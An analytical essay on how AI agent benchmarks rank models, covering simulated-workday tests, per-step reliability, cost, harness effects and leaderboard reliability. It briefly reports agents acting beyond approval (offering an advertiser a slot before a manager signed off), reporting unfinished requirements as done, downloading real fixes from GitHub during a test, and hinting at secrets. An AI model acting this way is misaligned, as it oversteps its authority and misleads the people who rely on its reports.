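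METR removes or repairs tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty graders, so its suite should contain few impossible ones. In this invented case, impossible jobs would account for a factor of five and the difference between newcomers and experienced staff for a factor of four. Together they would produce a 20-fold gap even if there were no disagreement about what the model can do. The true factors could be much smaller, but the calculation shows that a gap of about 30 times at 80% success isn't strong evidence that METR has mismeasured its own tasks. Impossible jobs would affect a comparison of 50% horizons less.

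Naam's evidence on growth is harder to answer. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did. If company tasks just took a newcomer four times as long, or if a fixed share of them were impossible, the internal horizon would be shorter but would still double at the same rate. Growth may look slower because employees hand over harder work as the models improve. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas a company's staff can stop asking for things that have become routine and try something more ambitious. This would hide some of the progress, just as Epoch's removal of mastered tasks from its automation test can hold down the average score. Four months is also a short period, so the true rate may differ from the one Naam sees. Still, if internal horizons keep growing slowly for another year, it will be difficult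 to argue that METR's doubling time applies to ordinary research work.

The internal figures can't show whether OpenAI's models or Google's are better at such work. An implied 12 minutes against 9 would be a lead of a third, which is smaller than the lead of Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 that METR's intervals were too wide to confirm. The two companies' tasks also differ, and different employees chose them. A fair comparison would require both companies' models to attempt the same tasks, which neither company has much reason to arrange.

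## Simulated workdays, and the time and money a test allows

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 frontier models in 56 simulated company environments, each of which gives an AI agent a nine-hour workday to manage rather than a single task. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%.

In each company the agent has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent has to answer routine requests by following company procedures and keep a project moving across several departments, although only colleagues can do some parts of it. New events during the day force the agent to change its priorities. Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did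 anything prohibited. A day counts as completed only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action.

The top two scores match 39 and 31 completed days out of 56, which is consistent with running each day once, though averaging several runs could give the same scores. With one run per day, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, or 6.4 if pairing the results by day halves the variance. If it is 6.4, Fable 5.2's 14-point lead is a little over two standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance.

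Wong's abstract names only the top two models. Any OpenAI model among the 18 must have scored below 55.4%. If Wong tested GPT-6.2 Astra, that would be a poor result for a model that leads GDPx and is level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's composite index.

### A similar test with a different leader

OpenAI does better on *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), another test of simulated workdays. Barres works at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts. The test gave 11 models jobs in a simulated organization on 100 different workdays, covering 60 occupations. The technical work is easy by design, and the difficulty comes from dealing with colleagues, played by another language model. These colleagues have their own goals and may press the agent for things it shouldn't give. A language model also grades each day, and the agent must pass every check.

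Barres and colleagues ran each day three times. These are eight of the 20 combinations of model and effort setting they tested:

| Model and effort setting | Passed, single run | Passed all three runs | Passed at least one | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 68.2% | 50.0% | 84.0% | $2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 57.3% | 36.0% | 81.0% | $7.54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 55.3% | 40.0% | 69.0% | $1.38 |
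| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 55.1% | 40.2% | 69.6% | $0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 50.0% | 40.0% | 61.0% | $7.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 48.7% | 34.0% | 65.0% | $1.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 47.0% | 24.0% | 71.0% | $2.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 20.2% | 7.3% | 37.5% | $0.33 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 10.8 points on a single run, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 18.2. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about once in 250 comparisons. But 20 configurations make 190 pairs, some of which will differ by luck, and after a correction for all 190 the lead is no longer statistically significant. Someone choosing only between these two models doesn't need such a strict correction, so the result is fairly good evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra on this kind of work.

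The two benchmarks may reward different strengths. According to Barres and colleagues, ORGWorld's simulated coworkers speak prewritten lines, and the agent mostly has to carry out procedures with many dependent steps. CoworkerBench puts more weight on whether the agent correctly identifies what it may decide, promise or share. The way Barres and colleagues chose their tasks is a less likely explanation. They kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which could put those models at a disadvantage, but the four included the predecessors of both leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

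Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how one counts the three runs of each day. GPT-6 Astra passed all three on 40% of days, compared with 24% for Opus 5.5 at max effort, but Opus 5.5 passed at least one on more days, 71% to 61%. Barres and colleagues emphasize the all-three figure because a working agent gets only one chance at each day, but that reason supports using the single-run rate. The all-three figure matters to an employer who wants to hand over the same kind of day repeatedly.

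### How small differences grow

Long tasks can spread models out because errors accumulate. If a task has n steps, every step must succeed and each does so with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Two models that are almost equal on one step can then be far apart on a hundred:

| Number of steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.5% reliable per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
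| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24.0 |
| 139 | 25% | 50% | 25.1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 7.5 |

The gap between the two models is widest on tasks that the better model finishes half the time, and it shrinks again on very long tasks because both models fail nearly all of them. In this example, the weaker model makes twice as many errors, so its chance of finishing a task is almost exactly the square of the better model's. If the better model's chance is x, the gap is about x − x², which is largest when x is one half.

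If an ORGWorld day consisted of 100 such steps, Fable 5.2's score would correspond to 99.6% reliability per step and Carbon's to 99.4%. A model that completed 20% of the days would get 98.4% of its steps right. The 13 lowest-scoring models might therefore be much closer to the leaders on short jobs than on full days. The all-or-nothing rule also compresses the differences among those 13 models.

### Testing the assumption

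A model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 68.2% chance of passing every day, it would pass all three runs of a day 32% of the time and at least one run 97% of the time. The actual figures are 50% and 84%, because some days are within its ability and others contain something it keeps getting wrong. METR's data shows the same clustering.

Multiplying the pass rates of individual checks gives a better estimate within a single day. An average CoworkerBench day has 5.7 checks. For the three strongest configurations, multiplying the pass rates for the average mix of checks gives an estimate of about 55% of days passed, and they actually passed about 60%. Part of the difference arises because the number of checks varies from day to day.

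The reliability of a step also depends on what else the agent is doing. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes five-hour sessions in which an agent works on many tasks at once, each with 10 to 30 dependent steps. As the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46, the completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. For a 20-step task, that is as if reliability per step fell from about 91% to 88.5%.

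Models that check their work can overtake models that make fewer mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes half of its errors has a 61% chance of completing 100 steps, the same as an agent that makes an error on 0.5% of steps and never fixes any. If the first agent fixed 90% of its errors, its chance would rise to 90%.

Agents still miss many of their own errors. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave 11 models 101 programming assignments in a simulated organization where 26 colleagues hold parts of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the required behavior but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Of the requirements that agents reported as done, 31% failed their tests. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments.

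Some errors also cannot be undone. In ORGWorld, a prohibited action fails the whole day, whatever the agent does afterward. In one CoworkerBench task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. On two of its three runs, GPT-6.2 Astra offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. It once tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email.

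### What the agents got wrong

The television task is typical of how the best models fail on CoworkerBench. The 11 models passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, such as correct figures, but 69.7% of those that depend on the agent's relationship to other people. Most days had checks of both kinds. When the three strongest configurations failed one of those days, they had passed every technical check 79% of the time.

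Models did worst on discretion and fairness, passing 61.3% of those checks. The most common mistake was refusing to reveal a secret while hinting at what it was. This accounted for 20% of these failures overall, and 29% among the three strongest configurations.

A higher effort setting reduced omissions of required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. Barres and colleagues also found that a model's score on Epoch's index strongly predicts its results on most checks (a correlation of 0.87) but only weakly predicts how well it keeps confidences (0.30). The second figure comes from only 36 checks, on which human reviewers and the AI judge agreed least often. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the leader on a general index will also be the best at keeping confidences.

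### What a long task costs

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 at max effort took an average of 44.1 minutes per task and cost an average of $26.54. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Fable 5.2 leads the index but also has the highest cost of the 73 models in the cost ranking. Both the score and the cost are averages over very different tests, so a typical exam question costs much less than $26.54 and a long office project may cost more.

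Long tasks are expensive partly because an agent usually has to reread the record of its work at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total reading. Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens on the index and wrote 275 million. At the full price of $8 per million tokens, the reading would have cost about $226,000, compared with $11,000 for the writing. But Anthropic gives a 98% discount on text that its servers have kept from an earlier request. A company's discounts can therefore affect a model's rank in a comparison at equal cost.

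Better results don't always take more time or work. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. With a limit of 40 minutes, Sol would probably have fallen further behind. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared 27 models on 191 tasks in the same harness and found that stronger versions of a model usually made fewer tool calls than weaker ones.

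### Equal cost

The CoworkerBench data show how a budget can change the ranking. This table includes only the settings whose average cost is within each limit, and ranks models by their best single-run score:

| Limit on average cost per run | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-6.2 Astra, 68.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, 57.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 55.3% |
| $1.50 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 55.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 55.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, 48.7% |
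| $0.50 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 55.1% | Hy4, 32.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 20.2% |

Carbon's lead at $1.50 is effectively a tie, but Fable 5.2 does fall in the ranking. None of Fable 5.2's settings costs less than $0.50, and the low-priced model Hy4 takes second place at an average cost of $0.16. A strict limit on each run would change the scores somewhat, because it would cut off the runs that cost more than average.

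Comparing models at equal cost favors cheap models and suits work that a company does in large volumes, but the result can change whenever a developer changes its prices. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1. A similar cut to Fable 5.2's price in future could raise its rank without any change in the model.

A buyer could also spend the same money on several attempts by a cheaper model. GPT-6.2 Astra can attempt a day three times for less than the price of one run of Fable 5.2 at max effort, and at least one of the three attempts passes on 84% of days. But the buyer would still have to identify an attempt that passed. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge finished days without the list of checks, four of them rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed ones. In a real company, the emails from all three attempts would also have gone out.

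### The best setting

Most developers compare models at their best settings, which favors models that make good use of extra reasoning. At low effort, Opus 5.5 passed 20.2% of the CoworkerBench days and Meta's Muse Wonder passed 33.3%. At max effort, Opus 5.5 passed 47.0% and Muse Wonder passed 35.0%. Settings with the same name also aren't equivalent across models, since GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only six reasoning tokens per run at low effort.

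Whether the best setting is worth its price depends on how much a failure costs. Moving GPT-6.2 Astra from low to max effort adds $1.85 per run and prevents about 13 failures per 100 days, so it saves money if a failed day costs more than about $14. For Fable 5.2, the break-even point is about $75. A failed workday could easily cost a business more than either amount, so for work like this, comparing models at their best settings is usually more relevant.

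According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), Fable 5.2 makes sense only at high effort. CoworkerBench results support this when Fable is compared with GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable's low setting achieved 85% of its max setting's score at about a seventh of the cost, but Astra's low setting scored higher than Fable's low setting and cost less than half as much.

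### Equal time

A time limit favors models that need few steps and companies with fast servers. It suits jobs where somebody is waiting for the result. Users can also pay for some extra speed. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the token price. If generating text took up all of the 44.1-minute average on the Artificial Analysis index, fast mode could reduce that average to about 18 minutes and raise the cost to about $53. A token limit would instead favor models that write concisely, even if each token is expensive.

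CoworkerBench counts every turn as 30 simulated seconds, so differences in server speed don't affect the results. At that rate, a nine-hour day would allow 1,080 turns. A model that thinks for ten minutes before sending an email uses no more of the simulated day than one that answers at once, so deadlines test whether an agent does things in a sensible order rather than how fast it responds.

The same clock complicates the comparison with people. Barres and colleagues had professionals do some of the workdays at a company new to them, with the clock running eight times faster than real time. Those without an AI assistant passed only 6.2% of the days. Most of the professionals had an assistant on the tasks used to compare people with agents. On those tasks, the average agent scored 26 points higher than the professionals on technical checks but only 1 point higher on discretion and fairness,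 and that 1-point difference could be due to chance. With more time, the professionals would probably have completed more of the technical work.

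## How far agent leaderboards can be trusted to rank models

Claude Fable 5.2 leads ORGWorld and GPT-6.2 Astra leads CoworkerBench, although both benchmarks simulate workdays. A ranking is most useful if it would change little with other tasks, harnesses or benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues used 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how far current rankings meet that standard. All but about 900 of the runs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that has tested 54 models on up to nine benchmarks. The rest come from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks from existing benchmarks.

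### Signal, noise and reliability

The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method that Lee Cronbach and other psychologists presented in 1972 for studying how much a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. For agents, it separates the variation in results by source. One source is how good each model is on average across all tasks and harnesses. Results also vary because a model may be unusually good at certain tasks or work unusually well in certain harnesses. The residual is the remaining variation, including chance differences between runs.

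For someone ranking models, only the average difference between models is signal. The other parts are noise, because they would change with a new sample of tasks and harnesses. Reliability is the signal's share of the total:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

It runs from 0, where the measured differences between models are all noise, to 1, where they are all signal. For ranking models on one benchmark, the formula is

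reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance between models, T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, H is the variance from models doing better in some harnesses than others, and R is the residual variance. The benchmark has t tasks, and each model runs in h harnesses. Adding tasks reduces T's contribution but not H's. Task difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because a hard task lowers every model's score without changing their order.

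Suppose M is 1, T is 1.5, H is 0.5 and R is 3.29. (The last figure is π²/3, the fixed residual variance of pass-or-fail results on the log-odds scale that Hardy and colleagues use.)

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

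Adding two harnesses would improve this ranking more than adding any number of tasks. This needn't take more runs, since 25 tasks in four harnesses require as many as 50 tasks in two.

If abilities and errors are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.76 means that two models picked at random are ranked in the right order about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For someone choosing a finished product, differences between harnesses are also part of the signal, so the same runs give a more reliable ranking. Suppose harnesses also differ in average quality (variance 0.5) and in which tasks they suit (variance 1.5). The signal for ranking agent systems is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. With 50 tasks, the noise is (1.5 + 1.5 + 3.29)/50, or about 0.13, and the reliability is 0.94.

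### Results for nine benchmarks

The real benchmarks follow the same pattern. These are the estimates for the nine in HAL:

| Benchmark | What an agent does | Tasks | Reliability for agent systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduces published scientific results | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | writes scientific programs | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
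| ScienceAgentBench | analyzes scientific data | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | handles airline customer service | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixes software bugs | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | solves programming contest problems | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | answers questions using files and the web | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | finds everyday information online | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
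| Online Mind2Web | operates live websites | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Agent benchmarks rank fixed agent systems more reliably than they rank models, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 for systems and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. They put 92% to 98% of randomly chosen pairs of systems in the right order, but only 63% to 87% of pairs of models.

The number of tasks explains very little of this. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the lowest reliability for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 and the highest. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 (on τ-bench Airline), and by almost nothing on four of the other benchmarks.

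Some of the low figures reflect missing data more than proven disagreement between harnesses. HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark, and most models haven't run in all of them. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in a second harness, so there is little data on whether a different harness would change the order. The method sensibly gives low confidence when data is missing, but this means that USACO's figure of 0.38 isn't evidence that the ranking depends heavily on the harness. Online Mind2Web has much better coverage, with results for 23 of the 26 possible combinations of its 13 models and two harnesses.

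HAL also tends to pair a general-purpose harness with one built for the specific benchmark. These probably differ more than two commercial coding products do, so HAL's results may overstate how much the choice of harness matters to a typical programmer.

### Whether different harnesses give the same order

Hardy and colleagues also calculate reliability between harnesses, which measures how closely the results from two harnesses agree on the relative standing of the same models on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58, so agreement there could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. In the worked example, reliability between harnesses would be about 0.65.

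Other researchers have reported large harness effects, including a spread of 24 points among six harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, give two reasons to be careful with such figures. Most come from a single run of each setup, although ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. Some harnesses may also be better connected to the benchmark than others. In one study, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

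Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning a model in the same one. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access. In early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of 12 differences between harnesses were reliably smaller than 5 points.

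A few pairings of model and harness were exceptions. These are the average numbers of the 45 hardest tasks that three of the models solved:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |

HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tie in Claude Code, but HY4-Preview scores higher in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek scores higher in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, either difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's 14-point gain from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode persisted across two runs in each harness. Opus 5.5 is far enough ahead to rank first whichever of these harnesses is used.

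*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also found changes in order among 66 model-harness combinations, although some pairings stayed good from one benchmark to another. But in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order on long AI research tasks in all three harness settings.

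Unlike HAL, *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran all ten of its models in all seven of its harnesses on the same 274 tasks. In all 20 repetitions of the test, choosing a separate harness for each model gave better results on new tasks than choosing one for all the models. So some models do work better in particular harnesses, although many of the published differences are no larger than a rerun would produce. Liu and Han found that the harness mattered most for models that were already close together.

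### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues find that, for ranking models across many kinds of work, adding more benchmarks improves reliability more than adding more tasks. The projected reliability is about 0.44 with one benchmark and rises to 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over all nine.

Testing on more benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable because it averages out advantages that a model has on only one benchmark. Squaring the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues report gives a variance of about 0.61 for lasting differences between models. Models' strengths on particular benchmarks add 0.27, their strengths in particular harnesses add 0.13, and harness advantages confined to a single benchmark add 0.30. With one benchmark and one harness, the reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or a little over 0.46, before counting noise from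 the tasks. With nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 shrink to a ninth of their size, and the reliability rises to 0.76. The 0.13 doesn't shrink, because all nine benchmarks are run in the same harness. Adding a second harness would raise the reliability to nearly 0.85.

Testing models on a few tasks from every benchmark can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost roughly $8,100, with a projected reliability of 0.71.

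Some evidence from outside HAL suggests that pooling works. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the ability their method estimates and compared that ranking with four other agent leaderboards, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. Where HAL contained a version of the same benchmark, they left it out of the estimate. On average, the estimated abilities put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside leaderboard, compared with 73% for a plain average of HAL scores. Three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models, and none of the four differences is statistically significant alone, but all four favor the estimated abilities.

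The comparison is also a reason to prefer a statistical estimate, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to a plain average when models have been run on different tests.

Adding noisy benchmarks won't make a pooled ranking much more reliable. CORE-Bench Hard has the strongest signal relative to its noise, especially in its own specialized harness, and the pooled ranking becomes less certain without it. A small set that includes a few good benchmarks could be more reliable than a large set of noisy ones.

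### The top ten on SWE-bench Verified

A reliability of 0.99 for agent systems describes a typical pair from the whole field, and HAL's field includes both strong and weak systems. Scores at the top of a leaderboard are much closer together, so the figure doesn't mean that a leaderboard can separate first place from second.

Huang compared all 45 pairs of entries in the top ten of the June 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. When each project had equal weight, 39 pairs had no clear winner. Five pairs had a clear winner regardless of the weights, and in the remaining pair the result depended on the mix of tasks.

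Some of the five clear results could be due to chance. If all ten systems were equally good, testing the 45 pairs at the usual 95% level would still produce about two false winners on average. When Huang corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 45 pairs had a clear winner.

More data would not settle every one of the 39 undecided pairs. Huang requires a lead of at least 2 points, to avoid treating a near tie as a practical advantage, so two systems whose true difference is 1 point would stay undecided however many tasks they attempted. A company that knows what it would cost to switch systems could set a different threshold.

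Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found the same crowding on a later version of the leaderboard. They went down the ranking and started a new group whenever a system was significantly worse than the current group's leader. The top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three groups in September 2024, but by September 2026 they spanned only 3.6 points and formed a single group. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single group.

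The test was sensitive enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 points, but no two neighbors in the SWE-bench Verified ranking were more than 1.4 points apart. The tasks hadn't become too easy for all the systems either, since the ten together still failed 9% of them.

Better grading would do more to change the leading group than to settle the order within it. For the median system, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that had previously passed. After this correction, the group level with the leader shrank from 23 of the top 30 systems to five. Eight pairs of neighboring systems in the ranking also swapped places. Dong and colleagues then deleted the same share of passes at random, and about as many pairs swapped, so the order of neighbors was already mostly noise.

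### Why close pairs are more often undecided than reversed

Giving each project equal weight changed the gap between two agents by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs, but Huang counted only one pair as dependent on the mix of tasks. Most pairs were too close to call. For example, Live-SWE-agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 79.2% of the tasks, and TRAE, running Doubao-Seed-Code, solved 78.8%. With equal weight for each project, TRAE leads by 78.0% to 76.8%, but the 95% intervals for these scores are about 14 and 15 points wide, so the 1.2-point lead is weak evidence that TRAE is better.

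When two systems have nearly equal scores, a shift of 2 points is enough to swap their order, but the new gap is still well within the range of chance. To show a real reversal, the system that was behind must now lead by more than chance would explain. Giving each project equal weight makes this harder to show, because a project with few tasks has a less certain score but counts as much as one with many.

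Anyone who looks only at the scores will therefore see too many reversals. Huang checked this with 300 simulated comparisons in which one system was better at every kind of task. A rule that ignored uncertainty misclassified 47 of them as depending on the mix of tasks. The rule Huang used identified the better system in all but one.

Larger changes to a test can reverse a ranking. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded agent runs on websites, human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an AI grader ranked GPT-4o first on the same runs.

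### Ordering a field and ordering its top few

All this seems to conflict with *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which found that rankings are easy to predict. The study covers eight benchmarks, seven of them from HAL. Ndzomga hid the results of some agent systems, used the others to choose a subset of the tasks, and predicted where the hidden systems would rank on the full benchmark. In one version of the test, the hidden systems all used a harness that appeared nowhere else in the data. In another, they were newer than all the other systems.

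With the best way of choosing tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 throughout. Score predictions were much less stable. They explained 90% of the variance in scores at best, but only 65% for an unfamiliar harness and 54% when Ndzomga hid a random fifth of the systems. A new harness can raise or lower every score relative to the prediction without changing the ranking. Hardy and colleagues likewise find that scores are less reliable than ranks on all nine HAL benchmarks, because an easier set of tasks raises every model's score.

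The most dependable method kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems had solved, because tasks that nearly every system passes or fails do little to distinguish between systems. This shortened the benchmarks by 44% to 70%.

Ndzomga's correlations are high partly because the chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, 39 of the 89 tasks predicted the ranks with a correlation of 0.98, but so did 39 tasks picked at random. The study also ranks agent systems, so an advantage from the harness affects both the predicted and the actual ranks. The study is good evidence that a shorter version of a benchmark ranks systems in almost the same order, but it doesn't show that the models would keep their order in another harness or on another benchmark, where Hardy and colleagues find low reliability.

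A high correlation for the whole field is also very weak evidence about the order of the top systems. The Terminal-Bench data covers 101 systems, which make 5,050 pairs, and only 45 of those, or less than 1%, are pairs within the top ten. A prediction that reversed the order of the top ten and ranked every other system correctly would still have a rank correlation of 0.998.

Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks from each HAL benchmark and compared the resulting order of models with the order from the full data. The rank correlation averaged 0.93, but models moved by four places on average, and a different model came first in about one sample in six. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the same model came first 99% of the time.

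Exam-style benchmarks have the same problem. Oh (2026), in *Position*, calls a lead fragile if it fails any of three lenient checks. A lead fails one of these checks if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer would reverse it. On a test with questions from 57 academic subjects, fragile leads were most common among the top ten models and became rarer as Oh extended the comparison to the top 60. Using more of the subjects made little difference to how common they were.

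Many leaderboards would be easier to trust if they reported groups instead of exact ranks. The results can support a single winner, but only if there is a real gap below it. In *TraceDance* (2026), which tests agents on tasks built from records of real use, nine models fall into three groups, and neighbors within a group don't differ significantly. Claude Opus 4.8 is alone in the top group, with a lead of 4.2 points, and it came first in 99.9% of random redraws of the tests. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether models can trace data problems to their cause, separates the best model from the worst but not neighboring models in the middle.

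### Getting more information from each task

If the top systems are tied because most tasks only record pass or fail, a finer score may separate them. Dong and colleagues tried this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose numerical scores divide the top ten models into three groups. When they recorded only whether each model beat the median human contestant, all ten tied, because five models passed 39 of the 40 problems.

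Raising the pass mark creates a new problem, because a single pass mark only separates models near one level of ability. A pass mark set at the contest winner's score divided the newer models into two groups and gave 89% of the older ones a score of zero on every problem. A numerical score can separate models over a much wider range of ability.

Some tests measure a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs, but score only pass or fail. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks from Terminal-Bench, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass or fail. On one task, speeding up a program for choosing investments, all three models passed every time, but Opus 5's typical solution made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two models' solutions made it only 1.3 times as fast. This is one task with three runs per model, so it can't show that Opus 5 is better overall.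 Only 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks measure such a quantity, and many jobs, such as fixing a bug, have no natural quantity to measure.

### How far the results carry over to the newest models

HAL's models include GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are more than a year old. Hardy and colleagues left out each model in turn to check that no single one determines their results, and the estimates barely changed. But that doesn't test whether the estimates would hold when a whole generation of models replaces the last.

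According to the formula, rankings of the newest models should be less reliable if those models are closer together in ability. The variance between models was 1 in the worked example. Among a few leading models it might be 0.1, so their abilities would be spread about a third as widely. If the benchmark's noise stays the same, 50 tasks and two harnesses would then give a reliability of 0.24 instead of 0.76, and even unlimited tasks would give only 0.29.

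The noise may not stay the same, however. In *Harness-Bench*, stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses when the test counted tasks with at least 80% credit, but this pattern almost disappeared when it counted only tasks with full credit. In Liu and Han, Opus 5.5's results were very steady across harnesses, but it passed over 90% of the ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks in every harness, which left little room for variation. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the harness's memory settings still strongly affect the newest models' results.

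A selection of tasks can also become outdated. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability can make medium-difficulty tasks easy, so that a shortened benchmark no longer separates the leading models. The study's Terminal-Bench data covers only three and a half months of new systems, which is a short test for a method meant to keep working as models improve.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares more recent models on 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%. Each score has a margin of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points from reruns. The order of the first two is therefore uncertain, but both are clearly better than Fable 5.1 on tasks of this kind. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Fable 5.1 was only 0.3 points behind Astra, compared with 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Chance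 alone probably can't explain that difference, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to be real, even among recent models.

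## Who ran the test, and what outside checking can establish

The reliability estimates of Hardy and colleagues take recorded scores as given, but two organizations can record different scores for the same model. They may use different harnesses, task versions or graders, and a developer also has a commercial interest in the result. In 2026, outside checking of published results ranged from none at all to an 11-week review of a developer's internal data:

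| Who ran the test or reviewed the evidence | Example from 2026 | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, on a private test | OpenAI: 50.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 35.8% for Claude Fable 5 on internal design tasks | nothing |
| Developer, on a public test | OpenAI: 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | the whole test |
| The benchmark's authors | OSWorld 2.0 team: 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the offline tasks | the whole test |
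| Outside evaluator, through the public interface | Artificial Analysis: 59.1% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | the whole test |
| Outside evaluator, on unpublished tasks | ARC Prize: 62.7% for Astra on semi-private games with the standard harness | a similar test on the public games |
| Outside reviewer with internal access | METR: how fast Anthropic's models are improving | the part that uses released models |

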